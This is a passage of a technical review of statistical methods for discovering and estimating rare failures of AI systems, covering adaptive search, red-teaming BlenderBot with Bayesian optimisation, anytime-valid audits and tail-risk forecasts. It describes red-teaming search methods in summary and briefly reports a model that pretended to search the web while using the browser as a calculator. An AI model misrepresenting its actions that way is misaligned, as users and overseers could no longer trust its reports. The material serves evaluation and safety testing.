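| No bandit scores for the planner | 6.2% | 33 |
| Fixed list of 200 questions | 4.5% | 6 |
| Random types of reasoning | 2.9% | 15 |

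The paper's main claim is that adaptive search finds 2.5 times as many failures as random testing. The fixed list is a stronger baseline, since a model writes it in one go and the tester needs no feedback. The full method found 1.6 times as many failures as that list, and the failures it found were somewhat more serious.

The bandit part of the method contributed little. To help the planner, the system gives each type of reasoning the score

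(failure rate so far) + √(ln *N*/*k*),

where *N* is the number of questions so far and *k* is the number of that type. Removing these scores lowered the failure rate by 0.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The formula suggests why. After 200 questions, 20 of them of one type, the second term is 0.51, while typical failure rates are below 0.1. The score therefore mostly shows which types the search has tried least. For rare failures, a tester would need a much smaller bonus for untried types.

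In the first round of ten questions, the full method found 0.3 to 0.7 failures on average, the same as the version that picks types of reasoning at random. By round 15, its lead had grown to a factor of 3.5. This fits the earlier result that a failure is much more informative than a pass. The planner can also learn from near-misses, because the formula counts an answer whose lower score is 4 as half a failure.

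Trying questions that another model has already failed is simpler than either approach and may find failures faster. Khairy and colleagues searched separately for failures of three OpenAI models, then tried each model's failed questions on the other two. GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three, failed 20% of the questions that GPT-4.1 had failed and 17% of those that GPT-4.1-mini had failed. When the full method searched for new failures of GPT-5.2-chat on all 20 transcripts, only 5.2% of its questions produced one. A tester who already has failures from a weaker model should therefore try those questions first.

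Five models from several companies all failed 124 of the 1,047 questions that had caused a failure. Khairy and colleagues call these universal failures. Some may instead be persistent grading errors, since the same grader judged every model.

In a check on 90 answers, the grader had a precision of 85% and caught 81% of the bad answers. But two-thirds of the 90 were deliberately poor, and precision falls when most answers are good. The failures fell into eight kinds, and the three most common were overconfident paraphrases, unsupported numbers and remarks attributed to the wrong speaker. The comparison of versions counted failures rather than kinds of failure, so it doesn't show whether adaptive search found a wider range.

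### Robots and cars with a stand-in

In tests of physical systems, a measurement can replace the grader. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* reports trials on a driving planner, a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a system that detects cars in photographs. Each system has a real test and a stand-in for it. For the driving planner, the real test is a simulation in which the planner's decisions change what happens next, and the stand-in is a playback in which they don't.

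The method predicts how badly each scenario will go in the real test, using a model trained on the real tests so far. It then corrects the prediction with results from the stand-in on similar scenarios:

corrected prediction = average prediction + β × (stand-in's average on a larger sample − its average on the paired scenarios).

Suppose the average prediction for some similar scenarios is 0.30 on a scale of danger. The stand-in averages 0.40 on the same scenarios and 0.50 on a larger sample from the same region, so these scenarios were probably milder than usual for the region. If β is 0.5, the corrected prediction is 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.35. β depends on how closely the two sets of results agree, and is zero if they are unrelated.

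To choose a batch, the method selects scenarios unlike those already tested, keeps the ones with a high corrected prediction, sorts them into groups, and tests one from each group.

For the driving planner, the researchers used 170 real tests, the first 20 of them random. The new method found a failure in about 32% of the tests, compared with 27% for the strongest competing method and 21% to 23% for random testing. On the real robot, with 30 tests, it found a failure in about 60%, compared with 50% for the competing method. There were only two repeats, and this difference was no larger than the variation between them. The new method found severe failures in about 20% of the robot tests, while the competing method found none.

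The stand-in contributed little to the driving result. In the regions with failures, its results correlated with the predictions for the real test at only about 0.15, so β was close to zero. In the car-detection trial, the correlation was about 0.5, and using the stand-in raised the share of tests with a moderate failure from 17% to 24%.

In that trial, removing the two steps that spread the search out raised the share of tests that found a moderate failure to 32%, but the failures were much more alike.

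The robot arm posed a different problem because its only results were success and failure. A version of the method without the exploration step did about as well as random testing on the arm, since it depended on which failures the first random sample happened to include. The driving planner's results were times to collision, so the model could learn from a near-crash. Graded results like these let a tester follow near-misses towards a failure, while pass-or-fail results usually give little information about where to search until the first failure.

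### Counting kinds of failure

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search designed to find out how many different weaknesses a model has. The search builds a tree of questions, and every branch starts from a public benchmark question that the tested model has already failed. The search picks a question whose descendants have often caused failures, or one that it has rarely used, and a language model writes a new question from it, either a close variation or one on a distant topic. The language model can search the web and run code to check the right answer.

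One study tested 12 models with 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks. The models failed 31% to 90% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Each question cost less than ten cents, so a full search of one model cost less than $50.

A program then grouped similar failures into clusters. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, failures on the new questions formed 19 clusters averaging 13 failures each, while failures on the original benchmarks formed four clusters averaging 60. For the other three models in this comparison, failures on the new questions formed 10 to 18 clusters and those on the benchmarks formed two to six.

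For Llama, the clusters contained roughly 240 failures from each source, so the extra clusters don't come from having more failures. They may come partly from the search writing several close variations on one question, which naturally form a tight group, whereas benchmark questions are more scattered. The clustering also left out 32% to 51% of the search's failures, depending on the model, because they didn't resemble enough others.

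The baselines were weak. Against Llama, 71% to 90% of the new questions caused failures, compared with 38% to 67% for an earlier method called AutoDetect and 35% to 46% for one called PAIR. Huang, Jiang and colleagues say that PAIR has a different purpose and include it only as a reference point. Without a comparison that uses the same writing model and tools but no tree search, we can't tell how much of the result comes from the search and how much from a strong model writing hard questions.

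GPT-5.2 graded the answers against the reference answers. Five people checked samples and agreed with all its verdicts, but accepted only about 94% of the reference answers as correct. An error rate of about 6% in the reference answers matters little when a model fails half the questions, but in a search for rare failures, false alarms would far outnumber real failures.

### An early search of a large pool

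Researchers have used Gaussian processes to find failures of language models since at least 2023. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) searched large pools of existing messages for ones to which a chatbot would give an offensive reply. A classifier scored each reply from −1 to 1, and a Gaussian process guided the search, with a penalty for messages worded too much like earlier finds.

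Of the messages chosen at random from a pool of a million, 0.8% led to an offensive reply from BlenderBot, a small chatbot. Of those chosen by the guided search, 10.3% did. With a budget of 20,000 messages, that means about 2,060 failures instead of 160.

A simple ranking also did well. Lee and colleagues used the classifier to rate the messages themselves and tried the most offensive first, which found a failure 7.8% of the time. A Gaussian process that also used the ratings reached 12.4%. They then removed the offensive messages from two pools, after which randomly chosen messages caused failures 0.6% and 0.8% of the time. In the first pool, the Gaussian process found about twice as many failures as the ranking (6.4% against 3.1%), but in the second both reached 3.4%.

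The same classifier guided the search and judged the results. Because the search selects for high scores, it also selects for messages that score high only because the classifier is wrong. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false positives and suggest having people judge some of the replies.

### How the trials compare

The table gives the share of tests that found a failure. The chatbot figures are for the version of the Gaussian process with the extra ratings.

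| System tested | Tests per search | Random or uniform | Adaptive | Strongest rival | What the trial measured | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline agent | 50 | 43% | 87% | 84% | Failures weighted by severity | Reference solution |
| Meeting assistant | 200 | 2.9% | 7.1% | 6.5% | Number of failures | Language model |
| Driving planner | 170 | 21–23% | 32% | 27% | Number and spread of failures | Measured time to collision |
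| Llama 3.1 8B (ProbeLLM) | 100 | Not tested | 71–90% | 44–67% | Number and clusters of failures | Language model with reference answers |
| BlenderBot | 20,000 | 0.8% | 12.4% | 7.8% | Number of failures and variety of wording | Classifier |

In every trial with a random baseline, the adaptive method's advantage over the best alternative was much smaller than its advantage over random testing. Some of these alternatives were simple rules, such as multiplying a failure rate by a severity score or ranking messages by how offensive they are. A tester can therefore get much of the benefit from any sensible guide to where failures are likely, without a complicated search method.

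None of these trials measured the number of runs until the first failure. The ProEval searches did, but failures were common in their pools. Finding more failures in total doesn't guarantee finding the first one sooner, as the first round of the meeting search shows.

The numbers of distinct failures are also hard to compare, because some studies measure spread between scenarios, some count clusters of errors and others measure variety of wording. A search can score well on any of these measures while repeatedly finding the same underlying fault.

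### Failures below 1%

BlenderBot is the only system in the table that failed in fewer than 1% of random tests. At its failure rate of 0.8%, random testing finds the first failure after about 125 queries, and the testers had 20,000. Severe failures were also rare in the car-detection trial, at 1% to 3% of tests, but that trial had no random baseline. So none of these trials tested adaptive search with a small budget on a system whose measured failure rate was below 1%.

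Work on rarer failures mostly estimates how often they happen. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes estimates of failure rates as low as a few in 100,000 from 1,024 labelled runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a model's internal activity to find partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure, then use more of their samples to continue those answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also use internal activity, so far in small models. These methods could help a tester who already suspects a particular failure, but they don't address which of 10,000 scenarios to try next.

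Broadwater and Broadwater study a problem closer to the one testers face, which is how to decide which prompts that passed a short first test should get more runs. They rank the prompts using the first results and what the prompts have in common. In their Gemma data, individual runs rarely failed, but nearly 4% of the prompts that passed the first test failed later.

Directly comparing search methods on rare failures would take many runs. Suppose a new method halves the average time to the first failure in the example with 20 bad scenarios among 10,000, from 476 runs to 238. Search lengths vary so much that researchers would need about 33 searches with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Those searches would take about 24,000 runs in total and cost more than $1 million at $48 per run.

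A replay like Maji and Chowdhury's would cost less. If one run is enough to show whether a scenario is bad, researchers could run all 10,000 once and then replay as many searches as they liked. This would cost about $480,000 at $48 per run, or $20,000 at $2. But all the replays would share the same 20 bad scenarios, so the researchers would need to repeat the trial on other collections before generalizing the result.

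## When to stop and what to report

A tester can stop after confirming one failure, but a tester who has found none has to decide when to give up. What the tester can conclude from finding no failures depends on how they chose the cases.

### What one failure proves

One confirmed bad case shows that this version of the model, with these settings, fails on that case more often than the threshold allows, whether the tester found the case through a guided search, a random draw or a hunch. But the tester can't tell from a single case how common such cases are.

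Testers tend to overestimate a case's failure rate if they use the runs that first drew their attention to it. Suppose 1,000 scenarios each fail in 10% of runs, and a tester runs each one five times. About nine of them will fail at least three times, giving observed failure rates of 60% or more. The rate in the report should therefore come from new runs.

The tester should also check that the model answered. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), which tests language models as managers in a simulated supply chain, 22 of the 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed in the first round. The software treated each failed call as an order of zero units and logged it as a rule violation. Another model's calls had failed because of a limit on requests per minute. *MANGO Arena* now counts failed calls separately from bad decisions.

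### Why the share of failures is misleading

The share of failures in a guided search depends on the search as well as the model. In the BlenderBot trial, for example, the share was about 13 times as high with guided search as with random testing.

Prompts picked because they caused misbehaviour before are also a poor guide to whether a new model is better than the last. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between ChatGPT models. Testing with prompts picked this way correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for replaying ordinary conversations.

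Even with random sampling, the estimated failure rate is biased if the tester stops at the first failure. If the true rate is 0.2%, the estimate (one divided by the number of runs) averages about 1.2%, because a few early failures pull the average up. A tester who plans to stop at the r-th failure, with r at least two, can remove this bias by estimating the rate as (r − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of runs.

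### Recovering the rate with weights

A tester who chose cases at random, but with unequal known probabilities, can still recover the failure rate. Suppose 10% of scenarios involve refunds, and the tester suspects that these fail more often. Before each run, the tester tosses a coin to decide whether to draw a refund scenario or another one. A typical result of 1,000 runs would be:

| | Refunds | Other requests |
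|---|---|---|
| Share of all scenarios | 10% | 90% |
| True failure rate | 4% | 0.2% |
| Runs | 500 | 500 |
| Failures | 20 | 1 |
| Weight of each run | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 |

The unweighted failure rate is 21 in 1,000, or 2.1%. Each run's weight is the ordinary probability of drawing that case divided by the probability the tester used. The weighted failure count is 20 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8 = 5.8, which gives the true rate of 0.58%. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) credits this kind of weighting to Horvitz and Thompson, who published it in 1952.

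The estimate is right on average, but it can be imprecise. The single failure among the other requests contributes almost a third of the total. With no such failure, the estimate would have been 0.40%, and with two it would have been 0.76%.

In an adaptive search, the probabilities change after each result, and the tester may never pick the same case twice. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) introduced weights for this situation. For a pool of N cases and M runs, the weight of the m-th result is

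1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)*q*) − 1),

where *q* is the probability with which the tester picked that case. If the choice is purely random, every weight is 1. With 500 runs on a pool of 10,000, a first case that was ten times as likely as under random choice gets a weight of about 0.15, and one that was a tenth as likely gets about 9.6.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used these weights to estimate how well language models classify text. The errors in these estimates were typically 25% to 50% smaller than with random sampling. The error was harder to judge from a single search, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time.

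Weighting cannot work if some cases that might fail had no chance of selection. If the tester in the example runs only refund scenarios, the weighted estimate is 0.4%, and more runs will not reveal the other 0.18%. A greedy search has the same problem at every step, because it selects the case it ranks highest with probability one and every other case with probability zero. Weighting is also impossible when a language model writes the cases and nobody knows how often users would write the same thing.

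The remedy is to keep some choices random. If each run has a one-in-four chance of being an ordinary random draw, every case keeps at least a quarter of its usual chance of being picked, so no weight in the simple formula exceeds 4.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used a mixture of this kind on school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 versions. Failures were highly concentrated. In one problem, 82% of a small model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. They learned which values caused failures and sampled those more often, which required up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. But their sampler learns only from failures, so it can't help find the first one. They also left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure.

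### What a clean random test proves

Now suppose the search found nothing. If the tester drew the cases at random and the overall failure rate is *p*, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n runs show no failures, the true failure rate is below 3/n at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that result. For example, 1,500 runs without a failure put the rate below 0.2%, which still allows nearly 2,000 failures in a million uses. If the grader catches only 90% of failures, the limit rises to 0.22%.

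A tester who runs a test of this size is quite likely to find no failures even when bad cases exist. In the earlier example, 20 of the 10,000 scenarios each fail in 30% of runs. A tester who runs 1,500 scenarios once each will see no failures about 40% of the time.

Testing also can't show which of two models is safer if neither fails during the tests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* describes a small model that its developers had fine-tuned to write safer code for checking passwords and other secrets. A test of 2,000 runs typically found no failures in either the original or the fine-tuned version. It took a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that the training had made failures rarer.

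The limit of 3/n applies to the average failure rate over all cases, and the limit for any one case is much weaker. Five clean runs of a single prompt rule out only failure rates above 45%. When Broadwater and Broadwater tested Qwen 2.5 7B, 16% of the prompts that had produced five safe answers produced an unsafe one in the longer test. Clearing every case separately takes far more runs, as the earlier example with 100 cases showed.

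### When the clean runs are related

The rule of three assumes independent runs. Suppose the tester instead picks 100 families of scenarios at random and does 15 runs in each. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the formula given earlier for correlated runs makes each family worth

15/(1 + 14 × 0.5) = 1.9

independent runs. All 1,500 runs are then worth about 190, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.2% to about 1.6%.

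A correlation of 0.5 would arise if a few families failed in half of all runs and the rest never failed. Fifteen runs of a bad family would almost certainly expose it, so the tester has in effect checked each of 100 families once. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of bad families. Those families fail half the time, so the bound on the overall failure rate is 1.5%.

This is the worst pattern for that correlation. If the families' failure rates instead follow a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling rates, the limit is about 0.9%. The tester can't learn from a clean test which pattern is right or how strong the correlation is, because every run has the same result. The tester has to estimate the correlation from earlier models or avoid the problem by spreading the runs over more families.

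### When the clean search was adaptive

The rule of three doesn't apply to an adaptive search, because the tester didn't draw the cases at random. If all 1,500 runs came from one family, the results provide almost no evidence about the others.

An adaptive search that finds no failures can also be stronger evidence than a random test that finds none, if the search is good at finding failures. Suppose the tester starts with even odds that the model has a bad case. If the search would find one 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability from 50% to 17%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. The tester can estimate the success rate by running the same search on a model with known faults.

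If some of the runs were ordinary random draws, the tester can apply the rule of three to those alone. With 375 random runs out of 1,500, the limit is 0.8%.

### Two hypotheses about an audit

Testers often look at the results before deciding what to run next and when to stop, which invalidates ordinary significance tests. A tester who checks the p-value after every run and stops when it falls below 5% will eventually report a problem, even if the model has none.

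Zhou, Vossler and colleagues designed a test that allows this freedom in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, which was introduced earlier. A failure mode, in their terms, is a subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of all cases and on which the model's average score is below a standard *q*. The audit tests two opposing hypotheses:

- **The model's null:** there is no failure mode.
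- **The auditor's null:** from run m onwards, every subgroup the auditor chooses is a failure mode.

The model fails the audit if the data reject the model's null and passes if they reject the auditor's null. If the data reject neither, the audit is inconclusive.

### Betting against the model

The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with $1 and, before each run, bets that the model will do worse than the standard. The odds are fair for a model that only just meets the standard, so if the model meets or exceeds it, no betting strategy can make money on average. A large profit is therefore evidence that the model falls short of the standard.

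Suppose the standard allows a 5% failure rate and the auditor bets on a rate of 30%. A failure multiplies the money by 0.30/0.05 = 6, and a pass multiplies it by 0.70/0.95 = 0.74. This is the likelihood ratio from the sequential probability ratio test. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.737 = 1, so the bet is fair. Six runs might go like this:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
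|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Money | $0.74 | $4.42 | $3.26 | $2.40 | $14.40 | $86.41 |

The auditor can reject the model's null at the 5% level once the money reaches $20. The running total is an e-process, meaning it is never negative and, if the null is true, its average is at most $1 whenever the auditor chooses to stop. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an e-process ever reaches 1/α under the null is at most α. If an auditor who stops at $20 got there more than 5% of the time, the average would exceed $20 × 0.05 = $1, the most the definition allows.

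The auditor can switch to a different subgroup after any run, as long as the next case is drawn at random from the chosen subgroup. Repeatedly running one case known to fail would prove only that this case fails.

The tester can use the same bet to show that a bad case exists. If no case fails in more than 5% of runs, every bet is fair or unfavourable, whichever case the tester picks. If a case fails in 30% of runs, the tester needs about nine runs of it to reach $20. To identify the bad case among 100, the tester can keep a separate account for each, starting with one cent. An account has to grow 2,000-fold to reach $20, which takes about 24 runs of the bad case.

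An auditor who misjudges the failure rate can lose money even when the model is bad. If the true rate is 10% and the auditor keeps betting on 30%, they will almost certainly lose nearly all their money in the long run, because the frequent small losses outweigh the occasional sixfold gains. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues therefore also tried a version that bases each bet on earlier results.

Another version reserves some money for later bets. After 20 clean runs, the original dollar would have shrunk to 0.2 cents, but five cents reserved for bets starting at run 21 would still be five cents. This suits an auditor who needs time to learn where the failures are.

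### What a passed audit certifies

To test the auditor's null, the auditor bets from run m onwards that the chosen subgroups meet the standard. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues proved that no valid test can gain from betting earlier, because until run m the auditor might still find a failure mode.

Suppose the standard again allows 5% failures and the auditor bets on 1%. Each pass multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so it takes 73 passes in a row to reach $20. A failure divides the money by five, which takes 39 passes to make up. If the auditor bets that the model never fails, 59 passes in a row are enough, as in the earlier plan for clearing a list, but a single failure loses all the money.

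The two null hypotheses can't both be true, so using both tests doesn't raise the overall chance of error above 5%. But passing an audit shows by itself only that at least one of the subgroups chosen from run m onwards met the standard, so a bad auditor will pass almost any model.

A passed audit certifies the model only if the auditor's strategy is consistent, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the strategy eventually settles on subgroups below the standard. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues proved that with such a strategy, the two nulls become exact opposites as m grows without limit. In that limit, passing means there is no failure mode.

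The auditor has to keep exploring until no sufficiently large failing subgroup could remain undetected. Random sampling with a suitable learning method can do this, and so can some bandit algorithms. A greedy strategy may not, because it can settle on the wrong subgroup.

Consistency is also only a long-run guarantee. If a failure mode makes up 5% of all cases, 40 random runs include only two cases of it on average, which is too few for the auditor to recognise it. As noted earlier, even a perfect auditor can miss a cluster of failures smaller than the minimum size.

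If the auditor generates cases instead of drawing them from real use, the conclusions apply to the generator's mix. A failure mode in that mix may be smaller than the minimum size in real use.

### How the audit performed

In the first experiment, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues used 448 difficult science questions and simulated whether a model answered each correctly. The standard was 85% accuracy, the minimum size was 5%, m was 40, and each audit used at most 250 observations. In the faulty versions of the model, accuracy in chemistry ranged from 25–40% to 60–77%.

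Over 100 repeats of each setting, the version that learned from earlier results and kept money back detected failure modes most often. An auditor who already knew the failing subgroup could finish in 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed faulty models. When the model had no failure mode, no method reported one.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories fell below the standard of 83%. The same version again worked best among the adaptive auditors. It learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency.

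The experiments support using the method for common failures in sizeable groups. Neither tested it on failures as rare as one in 500.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A developer may want to know what will happen in a million uses after testing only a thousand. Jones and colleagues forecast this from the most dangerous queries in a small random test:

1. Estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour.
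2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a line to how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

They fit the line to −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is a query's probability of producing a failure, against the logarithm of the number of queries. The logarithm of the highest probability therefore shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, so the forecast is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000.

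Forecasts about misuse that used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the misuse settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is much easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer.

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same source, so it can't use the results of an adaptive search. It also assumes that the worst queries in a small test follow the same smooth pattern as the worst ones after release. This second assumption is doubtful if bad cases are a separate kind. When 20 in 10,000 scenarios are bad, a random test of 100 includes none of them 82% of the time, and in those tests the ten highest probabilities all come from harmless scenarios.

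Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of samples needed for the first step by sampling from a less safe version of the model and weighting the samples to correct the estimate. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but the method requires access to the model's internals. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change a query's probability by several orders of magnitude, so the probability for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

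They then used 30% of a set of reworded queries to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But the set contained 25 versions of each original query and they split it at random, so nearly every original had versions in both parts. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the method works on entirely new queries.

The fine-tuning study also extrapolates from a less safe model. It reverses the effect of the training until failures become common, measures how often they occur, and uses the result to estimate the failure rate of the real model. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The tester needs both versions of the model and has to specify the failure in advance.

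In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that an answer crosses a severity threshold, using only the model's answers. They keep the 10% of random prompts with the worst answers, generate similar prompts whose answers are at least as bad, and repeat. If 30% of the answers after two such rounds cross the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. The method requires a graded measure of severity, such as the length of an answer. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

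Even with realistic prompts, a forecast can fail because the test environment is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues predicted that one model would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

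Forecasts are most useful when they separate minor failures from serious ones. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) gives the expected number of errors per million queries at six levels of severity, taken directly from test counts. It also fits a curve to the severities, but warns against extrapolating from it.

### What a report should include

- The model version, settings and dates of the test, and any changes during it.
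- The source of the cases, how the tester chose them, and how closely they resemble real use.
- The number of cases, families and runs, with failed calls counted separately.
- The grader, its known error rates, and who checked the reported failures.
- For each bad case, the number of new runs and how many of them failed.
- The stopping rule, including whether the tester looked at the results before deciding to stop.
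- For any overall failure rate, the random runs or weights behind it and the margin of error.
- For a clean random test, the highest failure rate it leaves possible and the assumed correlation between cases.
- For a clean adaptive search, the smallest group of failures it looked for and how often the same search finds known faults.
- For a forecast, the number of uses it covers and the assumptions behind the extrapolation.
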